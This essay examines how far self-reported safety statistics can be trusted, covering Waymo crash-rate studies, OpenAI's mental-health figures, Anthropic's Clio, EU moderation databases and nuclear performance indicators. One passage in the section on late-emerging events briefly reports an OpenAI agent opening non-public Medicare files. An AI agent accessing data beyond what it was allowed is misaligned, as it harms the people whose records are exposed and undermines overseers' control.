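Waymo's cars drove just under 50 million miles without a human driver in this period, so 64 crashes is a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas were in 901,525 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, a rate ratio of 0.32 (1.28/4.06).

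Almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, because the human count is so large. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96/√64), or 1.278, gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the published one. The interval is well below 1, so chance alone could hardly explain the difference.

The results for single cities are less certain:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
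|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

We can conclude almost nothing from the Austin figure. Waymo had two crashes there and would have had 1.9 at the human rate, but two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. In San Francisco, the interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is roughly 0.44 to 0.96, which only just excludes equal rates.

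The mix of cities barely affects the overall result. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there gives 192 expected crashes, and Waymo had 64, a reduction of 67%. The mix could have made the overall result look too favorable because Waymo drove over half its miles in Phoenix, which has the highest human crash rate. That may be partly because Arizona's reporting threshold is $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

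### How much depends on judgement

Teoh and colleagues say that perhaps the main limitation of their study is the subjective coding of which crashes were reportable, and their comparison with human drivers depends heavily on it. Before coding, they had 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Counting all of them would put Waymo at 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 definitely reportable crashes would put it 88% below.

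Waymo would have needed 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate. For it to have had that many, 139 of the 308 driverless crashes coded as "no" would have to have been miscoded. Errors on that scale seem unlikely, but smaller ones are quite possible.

The researchers checked their coding against mentions of the police elsewhere in the reports. Police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. The researchers took this as a sign that they had counted too many crashes rather than too few. That isn't obviously right, because there were 577 "no" crashes, and 16% of them is about as many as the "maybe" and "yes" crashes with police involvement combined. Counting 16% of Waymo's 308 "no" crashes would add 49 crashes and shrink the reduction from 68% to 44%. This is a harsh test, since police can attend a minor crash without filing a report.

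Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, repeated the judgement using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, which applied a written version of the reasonable-person test to the same kind of narratives. On a set of crashes chosen to match the IIHS set, the model coded 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, they would total 79, and Waymo's rate would still be 61% below the human rate.

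Nearly all the narratives contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some completely. Even the unredacted text often leaves out relevant facts. Jang found 512 reports that named a police agency in a separate field, and the model coded 47% of those crashes as not reportable, nearly always because the narrative didn't mention the police. Missing text tends to make a crash more likely to be coded as not reportable, which favours the company. The IIHS researchers avoided part of this problem by taking airbag deployments from the report's separate airbag field.

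The companies' wording matters more for judging blame. Jang looked at 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the robotaxi had struck the other vehicle. From the narratives, the model identified the robotaxi as the striking vehicle in only seven. The IIHS estimate that the automated car was the main contributor to about 14% of reportable crashes also relied on narratives, so it deserves less confidence than the crash rate.

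### Mileage, empty cars and different streets

Waymo supplied its own mileage of 50 million miles. For its 64 crashes to match the human crash rate, the true mileage would have to be about 16 million. The human mileage is an estimate and not very stable. The federal figure for San Francisco, excluding freeways, rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, while the figure for Phoenix fell from 24.3 billion to 19.8 billion. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting, but found that it did not substantively change their conclusions.

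Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which is a problem for claims about injuries. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty when they crashed. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied cars. This helps explain why Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, a bigger reduction than for crashes overall.

As a rough correction, if the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Jang, using a larger set of companies, found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Neither correction is exact, because cars with passengers may also take different routes at different times than empty ones. Having fewer people in danger is a real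 benefit, though extra traffic from empty cars could reduce or reverse it.

Waymo's cars also drove on different streets from the average human driver. The IIHS study excluded freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, because driverless Waymo cars didn't use them at the time. But it compared Waymo's driving in San Francisco with human driving across a wider urban area that includes Oakland, because the federal mileage data cover that whole area. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Without mileage for each kind of road, nobody can tell how much the difference in streets affects the comparison.

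Waymo accounts for location differently in its own comparison, using county data and weighting the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The table compares the two human benchmarks, using Waymo's figures through December 2025. The last column removes the allowance for unreported crashes.

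| City | IIHS: human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark, reported crashes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.98 | 1.35 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.50 | 1.70 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.34 | 2.27 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 7.47 | 5.08 |

Waymo's and the IIHS's benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles once both include only reported crashes, but in San Francisco Waymo's is four times as high. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in risk, because dense city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. If so, the IIHS comparison understates Waymo's safety in San Francisco. But to use the higher benchmark, an outsider must either accept a model that Waymo's researchers developed or rebuild it from location data the company publishes.

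### Deaths and other rare events

The IIHS study doesn't support a firm conclusion about deaths. Human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over the 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and Waymo reported none. (The researchers assumed that no company had hidden a fatal crash, because the press would have noticed.) But a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time (e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33).

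The rule of three puts the upper limit on Waymo's rate at 3/50, or 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, which is 2.7 times the human rate. Waymo would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, regardless of who caused it, to bring the limit down to the human rate. This is less than the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, partly because IIHS counts every driver in a fatal crash separately.

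Some other categories have nearly as little data. Waymo's driverless cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, which gives a rate ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, compatible with either a large improvement or a serious problem. Longer records help. Over 170.7 million miles, Waymo counted seven crashes that injured cyclists, where its human benchmark implied 46. It also reported 0.02 crashes per million miles causing serious injury or death, against a benchmark of 0.22, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 38. This is the closest evidence on deaths, but the category also includes serious injuries, so a good result does not show that a fleet causes fewer deaths.

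### Do other studies agree?

Waymo's researchers have published a series of studies comparing its robotaxis' crashes with those of human drivers. According to Jang's summary of these studies, the first covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Another covered 56.7 million miles, split crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

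Waymo's figures to December 2025 show an 82% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as the 81% in the IIHS study, although the two counted different sets of crashes. Waymo included nearly every crash in which anyone reported an injury, which gave 0.71 per million miles for its own cars and 3.90 for the human benchmark. The IIHS study included only crashes that a person would have reported to the police, which gave 0.28 and 1.49. Both rates were about two and a half times higher in Waymo's count, so the percentage reductions were similar. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on which injury crashes are counted, provided that the analyst applies the same rule to Waymo's cars and to human drivers.

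Using the wrong units can also reverse the result. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make a fleet that matched human drivers look over 70% worse than them. Both Waymo and IIHS counted crashed vehicles.

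Di Lillo and colleagues, in a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, used liability claims instead of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, other people made nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, 88% and 92% below the rates for human drivers in the same areas. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only people driving recent cars, which have better safety equipment.

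People outside the company file liability claims to get compensation, so the company can't keep a claim out of the count by wording a crash report mildly. But when another driver hits a robotaxi from behind, there is usually no claim against the robotaxi's operator. Claim counts therefore partly measure fault, which may be why the reductions are larger than 68%. The injury figure is also based on only two claims. A 92% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 25, and with so few claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70% to 99%.

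Jang compares the types of crashes that robotaxis and human drivers have, not how often they crash, so the comparison needs no mileage data. The robotaxi data cover every company that files reports on automated driving systems, and the human data come from a national sample of police-reported crashes. In a rear-end crash between two vehicles, one strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio of strikers to struck for human drivers as a group is 1. For driverless cars it was 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23. The IIHS counts for Waymo give a similar ratio of 0.15, with two vehicles striking and 13 struck.

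Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The driverless share was between 19% and 56% of the human share, depending on the definitions, and the IIHS figures imply 47%. Turns across another vehicle's path were similarly under-represented, although that finding depends more on the model's reading of the narratives.

These results don't show how often robotaxis crash. A fleet with twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix of crash types. The rear-end result also assumes that how often a car is struck depends only on how much it is on the road. If robotaxis brake abruptly and cause other drivers to run into them, the ratio makes them look safer than they are.

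The studies therefore agree in direction, but they share a good deal of their data:

| Study | Main finding | Source of crash data for the automated cars | Source of their mileage | Who did the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 68% fewer reportable crashes | Companies' reports to NHTSA | Waymo | IIHS |
| Waymo | 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo's reports to NHTSA | Waymo | Waymo |
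| Di Lillo and colleagues | 88% fewer damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims | Claims by other people | Waymo | Swiss Re with Waymo |
| Jang | Different mix of crashes | Companies' reports to NHTSA | Not needed | Outside researcher |

The IIHS study and Jang's analyze the data independently of Waymo, but their data on its cars comes from the company. The claims study uses some data that is independent of Waymo, but its analysis isn't independent. Neither the data nor the analysis in Waymo's own work is independent, although the company publishes the report numbers and mileage that others need to repeat its counts. Every study that uses mileage for Waymo's cars gets it from Waymo. Agreement between studies that start from the same crash reports is good evidence that the analysts made no serious mistakes, but it can't reveal a crash that Waymo failed to report.

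Even the analysis isn't fully independent. Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with several Waymo researchers to write a checklist for studies of this kind, and Waymo quotes IIHS's head of research under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". Such ties are normal in a small field and don't suggest bias, but they do mean that the two groups may share assumptions.

It is less clear how far the results apply to a new city. Jang's paper on insurance pricing, which draws on 648 Waymo crashes, estimates how much weight an insurer should give a city's own record rather than the average of all the cities. That weight was between 0.12 and 0.46. If a city's own record gets less than half the weight in an estimate for that city, a claim about a city where Waymo has never driven should be much more tentative.

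Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused many crashes. In July 2026, Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reported that Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Under the Standing General Order, companies don't have to report such events unless they end in a crash, and NHTSA declined in 2026 to add near misses because of the burden on companies.

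### Companies that publish no mileage

IIHS researchers coded crashes from every robotaxi company in the same way, but could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the others publish little or no mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Amazon-owned Zoox, and 10 for the remaining companies together.

Of Cruise's 50 crashes, 41 involved cars with no human driver aboard, and 32 of those were in San Francisco. At the human rate there of 2.40 crashes per million miles, 32 crashes would be expected in about 13 million miles. Cruise's driverless cars therefore had a lower crash rate than human drivers only if they had covered more than that in the city. The public crash data aren't enough to determine whether they had, but the cars' total mileage in San Francisco would be.

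Crash reports can also be incomplete. In 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise, which had failed to fully report a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

Raw crash counts can't substitute for crash rates. Companies had reported 45 fatal crashes under the order by late 2024, and 40 of them involved Teslas, mostly with driver-assistance systems rather than robotaxis. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out, in the report Engadget describes, that Tesla has more cars with these systems on the road than other companies and collects more crash data from them in real time. Its higher count may therefore reflect more cars in use and a larger share of crashes being recorded.

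Companies also fill in the same form differently. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 gives 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's, so a researcher who used this filter to study all driverless cars would be studying almost only Waymo's. Tow records can also mislead. Fleet operators often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash therefore makes serious reversing crashes look ten times as common among automated cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

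### Why disengagement reports could not rank companies

California's disengagement reports included mileage, but the events they counted were a poor measure of safety. A disengagement happens when the test driver takes over from the automated system or the system hands back control, whether or not there is any danger.

Suppose two companies test identical software. The first tests on wide suburban roads and tells its drivers to take over only to prevent a collision, so they take over once every 10,000 miles. The second tests in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over whenever the car hesitates, so they take over once every 500 miles. A ranking by miles per disengagement would make the first company look 20 times better. That company could improve its position further by adding easy miles or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, although waiting longer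 would make its testing more dangerous.

Correcting for this would require knowing each company's routes, its takeover rules, and how many takeovers prevented a crash. The company would have to estimate that last number from its own simulations of what would have happened without the takeover. Crash reports have their own problems of definition, but a company can't change the number of collisions by changing its instructions on when to record a takeover.

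## Figures reported for chatbots, AI agents and online platforms

Chatbots and AI agents seem to have no public record comparable to the robotaxi crash data. Somebody has to find and classify harmful conversations, and normally only the user and the companies running the service have the text, so most published figures are the developer's own estimates. Social media companies offer a better test of what happens when a regulator collects such figures. Since 2023, the largest of them have had to send the European Commission a record of each decision to remove or restrict content. Researchers who compared these records with the companies' own reports found large discrepancies.

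### OpenAI's mental-health figures

OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

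These figures describe ChatGPT's users but don't measure how it affects them. Platformer noted that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in distress. A safety claim has to be about how the chatbot responds to those users.

OpenAI made such a claim too. It said that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had reduced poor responses by 65% to 80%. A poor response was one that didn't fully comply with OpenAI's own written guide to good behaviour in these conversations. The company measured the change in three ways:

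| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer poor responses in real use (OpenAI's estimate) | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fewer poor responses according to clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630) | 42% (507) |
| Share of hard test conversations handled well, previous GPT-5 and new | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

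All three measures show improvement, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. But they use different baselines, so the clinicians' ratings don't confirm the 65% figure. The hard test conversations don't confirm it either, because OpenAI picked examples likely to produce bad answers and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

The estimate for real use is closest to what a regulator would want, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI published the 65% reduction without the rates before and after. Poor responses might have fallen from 20% of these conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. In the first case, ten times as many people would still get a poor response.

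The mix of conversations may also have changed. Around the same time, OpenAI began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and the post doesn't describe a random split of users between the old model and the new. OpenAI also used the same guide to train the model and to grade it, so the score can't reflect any way of doing harm that the guide omits.

Outsiders could check little of this. Georgetown Law (2025) noted that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified the conversations, and that it was unclear how independent the clinicians were. The clinicians belonged to OpenAI's network of physicians, whose members also wrote model answers and advised on the approach. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that even an outside panel with full access would have produced somewhat different numbers.

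People outside OpenAI can test the chatbot's behaviour by talking to it. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental-health crises. That finding supports the claim that the model improved, but not the figure of 0.15% or the size of the improvement among real users, because both depend on conversations that only OpenAI can count.

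### What a flagged share means

OpenAI has to find these conversations automatically, and it warns in a footnote that a detector for something rare may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A worked example shows how much this can matter, using invented error rates because OpenAI's post gives none.

Suppose a classifier flags 0.15% of users. It has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the users who really are planning suicide, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If the true share is p, then:

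0.0015 = 0.8 × p + 0.001 × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives 0.0005/0.799, or about 0.06%. The true share is less than half the flagged share. Per million users, the numbers look like this:

| | Planning suicide | Not planning suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 501 | 999 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 125 | 998,375 | 998,500 |
| Total | 626 | 999,374 | 1,000,000 |

Two-thirds of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of users. The estimated true share also depends heavily on the false-positive rate. It would be 0.19% with no false positives and about 0.13% with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. At a rate of 0.15%, there might be no true cases. Someone who knew only the flagged share couldn't tell which of these situations was real.

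Comparisons over time have the same problem. If OpenAI halved the false-positive rate in this example while users stayed the same, the flagged share would drop from 0.15% to 0.10%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that suicidal planning had fallen by a third.

OpenAI's figure is not necessarily too high. The company may have corrected for errors before publishing, and a classifier that misses many cases would lower the figure. But a regulator that receives a flagged share also needs the classifier's error rates, and disclosing them reveals no trade secrets. It also needs to know how the developer estimated them, since finding missed cases means reviewing a sample of conversations that the classifier did not flag. With a true share of 0.06%, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about six cases, so sensitivity is usually the less reliable of the two estimates.

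### Calls for regular figures

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, responded to the October figures in a New York Times essay, which also ran in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He called the release a small step and objected that it lacked the historical comparisons needed to show whether things had improved. He wanted OpenAI to report regularly on mental-health risks, perhaps quarterly, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do with other safety data. He conceded that such reports are imperfect, but thought they put pressure on companies and let the public follow progress.

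OpenAI had not committed to repeating the exercise and cautioned that later measurements might not be comparable. Its next two updates don't contain the figures Adler asked for. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly users and promises new ways of testing long conversations. If the share with signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people a week, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it had.

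OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports numbers, all from internal tests. For instance, "safe-response performance" improved by 50% in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. This figure is hard to use without a starting point. Increases from 40% to 60% and from 60% to 90% are both relative gains of 50%, but the first leaves a failure rate of 40% and the second leaves one of 10%.

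These updates, published four and nearly seven months after the original post, added evidence about how the model behaves in tests but not about how often the problem arises in use. Adler's request seems methodologically reasonable because a series with a fixed definition can show trends even when the level is wrong, provided that the errors stay roughly constant. OpenAI could keep refining its classifier and still run the old version alongside the new one for a quarter, so that readers could connect the two series.

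### Counting conversations without reading them

Privacy is a common reason for publishing so little. Anthropic has built a system, Clio, that deals with part of the problem by having a language model do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
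2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are similar.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still reveals something private.
5. A model arranges the remaining groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

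The output lists topics and each topic's share of conversations. In a sample of a million conversations with Claude, for example, web and mobile app development accounted for over 10%. Such summaries could supply the exposure figures that safety claims often lack, such as the proportion of conversations about medicines. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that summarizing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so a developer could hardly refuse a regulator on grounds of expense.

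Anthropic tested Clio mainly on conversations it had generated itself, so that it knew the correct topic of each. On 19,476 generated conversations covering 20 ordinary topics in 15 languages, Clio assigned 94% to the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to the model's tendency to avoid harmful material, which also made the generated conversations worse. Staff checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. In a separate privacy check on 5,000 conversations, no group that reached analysts contained private information.

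These results are good for common topics but less informative about rare ones. In the manual review, about 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't belong there. If even a small fraction of ordinary conversations ended up in a group about suicide, they could outnumber the real cases, as in the classifier example. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

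Clio has been more useful as a check on Anthropic's other safety systems. Claude scored conversations for how concerning they were, and Anthropic compared the scores with the flags from its usual classifiers. The classifiers were wrongly flagging job applications and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. If every conversation in that group broke the rules, a count of flags would have understated the problem by a factor of about three. A weakness of the comparison is that it treated Claude's scores as correct, though they matched human reviewers' scores well but not perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.84).

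The published results on misuse describe individual cases and don't include rates, so the capture rate is unknown. Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, and accounts reselling access to Claude. The Clio paper doesn't give the number of accounts or their share of traffic. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected harms after it launched a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, but it published no rate for those either.

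Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections for safety investigations. It turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic probably needs these exceptions to stop individual users. Even the ordinary output has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies the extraction of private information from Clio's summaries. A regulator shouldn't assume that such a summary is anonymous just because a model wrote it.

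The 2024 version of Clio would also be limited as a regulatory tool. Its published results leave out business customers, and it didn't support analysis by location, so a national regulator couldn't have obtained figures for its own country.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, makes online platforms report their moderation decisions in two ways. For each decision to remove or restrict something, a platform sends a short structured record to the Transparency Database, which the European Commission runs and anyone can download. Large platforms also publish periodic reports with totals. An outsider can therefore compare the records with the totals, although both come from the platform.

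Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared eight social media platforms' own reports with all 353 million records the platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. According to its own report, X took over 2 million actions in 54 days, and automated systems carried out 74% of those against accounts. In the database, X submitted about 466,000 records over the 100 days and marked every one as involving no automation. Every record also showed X acting on the same day the content appeared, which isn't plausible for human moderators.

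Other mismatches look more like differences of interpretation. Facebook and Instagram reported removing over 90% of content automatically, but marked no records as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta, which owns both, may have chosen "partially automated" because people check the accuracy of its systems afterwards. They disagree with that choice because no person takes part in the decision. Snapchat recorded several hundred notices from "trusted flaggers", a legal status that no organisation held at the time. Snapchat had an internal programme with the same name.

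The reporting form causes some of the problems. The original database had no option for actions against accounts, so platforms selected "other" and typed in a description. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million records from November 2023, covering shops and app stores as well as social media, and concluded that the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) likewise attributes the problems to both the data and a database that doesn't meet platforms' reporting needs.

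*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) tracks Instagram's account terminations over several reports. The database held 41% fewer than Instagram's own report in one period, 30% fewer in the next (12.6 million against 18.0 million), and 28% more in the one after that. Because the gap changes direction, no fixed correction would remove it. The two sources use different terms, "restriction" and "termination", which may explain part of the difference. Instagram's outside auditor noted that the company had no fully standardised process for reconciling the two sources.

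The same study contains an example of a misleading total. Instagram's content removals fell by 67% from its second report to its third, from 37.0 million to 12.1 million, without explanation. Nearly all of the fall was in spam. Excluding spam, removals fell by only 6%, from 7.4 million to 6.9 million.

In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for the reports and changed the database to match. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) repeated the comparison for the second half of that year, with 630 million records, in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The table gives the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, for which the two sources should agree.

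| Platform | Database (millions) | Platform's own report (millions) | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.9 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 | 29.95 | About 180 |
| X | None | 20.87 | – |

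Mislabelling explains only a little of this discrepancy. In the database, 1.76 million of Snapchat's actions are labelled as following notices from users and others, while its report lists about 3,000. Counting all 1.76 million as own-initiative actions would raise the database total for that category to only 2.4 million, against nearly 20 million in the report.

Exposure figures also had errors. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even after adding every business and an average month's tourists, the researchers reached only 28.5 million. Google complained that the guidance on counting users was unclear and said that privacy protections made it hard to recognise one person on several devices. Dividing incidents by YouTube's figure would give a rate that was too low. Public statistics were enough to reveal the error in this case, but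 population sets no similar limit on a count of conversations.

The new templates do require platforms to report the error rates of their automated moderation, which OpenAI's figures lacked. These are precision, the share of flagged items that really break the rules, and recall, another name for sensitivity. A reader can correct a flagged count by multiplying it by precision and dividing by recall. In the earlier example, 0.15% × 0.334/0.8 gives 0.06% again. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, so if those numbers are right, the true number of violations is about 1.8 times the number its systems flag.

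YouTube's figures show why accuracy alone is a poor measure. For user content, it reported 98.9% accuracy and a recall of 0.0015. Taken literally, its system missed 99.85% of violations but still had high accuracy because about 99% of the content broke no rules. A system that never flagged anything would have had about the same accuracy. It seems more likely that YouTube measured recall in an unusual way or made a mistake, since its reported recall for ads was 0.9996, but the published data don't show which.

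Most of the explanations that researchers found for the discrepancies involve definitions, old internal systems and careless form-filling, so I would not read these audits as evidence that platforms lie. Even so, when two figures disagree, a regulator knows only that at least one is wrong or measures something else, and has to check the underlying records to find out which. When they agree, as Facebook's totals nearly do, both may come from the same internal count. The database also contains only decisions that platforms made, so it can't reveal harmful content that nobody noticed.

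AI developers would probably do no better than the platforms at first. All eight platforms still had problems with format, timing, consistency or completeness, even though they had more than two years of practice, a legal duty and, by the end, a standard template.

### Events that come to light late

Timing matters even when a company reports honestly. In the second half of 2025, the median delay between a decision and its record reaching the database was 30.9 days for X and 17.6 days for TikTok. These platforms already knew what they had done, but an AI developer may not know what its agents have done.

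In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in September. If the company had owed a regulator a summary one month after each quarter ended, its April to June summary would have honestly omitted the event, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. A regulator that applied the rule of three to that quarter's count of zero would have been using an incorrect count.

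If OpenAI counted incidents by the date of discovery, the next summary would list the event under July to September, next to usage figures for the wrong months. If it counted them by the date they happened, it would have to reissue the earlier summary. The second method gives the correct rate, but the most recent quarters will nearly always look safer than they were, so a regulator should wait for revisions before treating a fall in incidents as real. Recording both dates for each incident would let the regulator estimate how long to wait.

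## How self-reported safety figures have fared in other industries

Online platforms have sent regulators records of their moderation decisions only since 2023. Some other industries have reported on their own safety for decades, and in several, outsiders eventually found a way to check the figures. Five cases are especially useful for AI because their arrangements for checking differed so much.

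### Nuclear power: inspectors who can see the records

US nuclear plants have sent quarterly performance indicators to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since 2000. The 17 current indicators are counts, rates or percentages. The NRC gives each one a colour, from green (acceptable) through white and yellow to red, and inspects a plant more closely if an indicator is no longer green.

One indicator is the rate of unplanned scrams, which are rapid emergency shutdowns of the reactor. To calculate it, the plant multiplies its scrams over four quarters by 7,000 and divides by the number of hours the reactor ran. Three scrams in 6,500 hours give a rate of 3.2, which is rated white because it exceeds 3. Three scrams in 8,000 hours give a rate of 2.6, which is rated green.

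Until July 2026, inspectors verified the indicators every year under a separate procedure, NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2024). The table shows what they compared for four of the indicators and gives the thresholds from NRC's *Quarterly Performance Indicators*.

| Indicator | Leaves green when it is | What inspectors compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours | Above 3 | The plant's reports on individual events, and its hours of operation |
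| Leakage of reactor coolant | Above 50% of the plant's limit | Daily measurements in the operating logs |
| Performance in emergency drills | Below 90% | Records of real emergencies, formal exercises and a sample of drills |
| Failures to control workers' radiation exposure | Above 2 | Exit records for workers with higher doses, at least ten of them in detail |

Inspectors generally checked a sample of the data, but they checked all the data behind an indicator the first time a plant reported it. They could also watch technicians take a coolant sample to see whether the measurement was sound. At a site with two reactors, these checks took 25 to 31 hours a year, at most about 1.5% of the time spent on routine inspection there.

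Nuclear plants report performance indicators to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voluntarily, but federal rules require any information they give the NRC to be complete and accurate, so a wrong figure can be a violation. The plant normally corrects the figure and looks into the cause. If the error would have changed the level of oversight, or if errors keep recurring, the NRC can use a stronger procedure, *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (revised in 2026). Under this procedure, the NRC turns the indicator grey on its public website and, where feasible, collects the data itself until it trusts the plant's reporting again.

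The safety figures that nuclear plants report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) seem to have been mostly accurate. King (2026) told the commissioners in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that checks of these figures had produced very few violations in 25 years, and that very few of the errors had changed how closely the NRC oversaw a plant.

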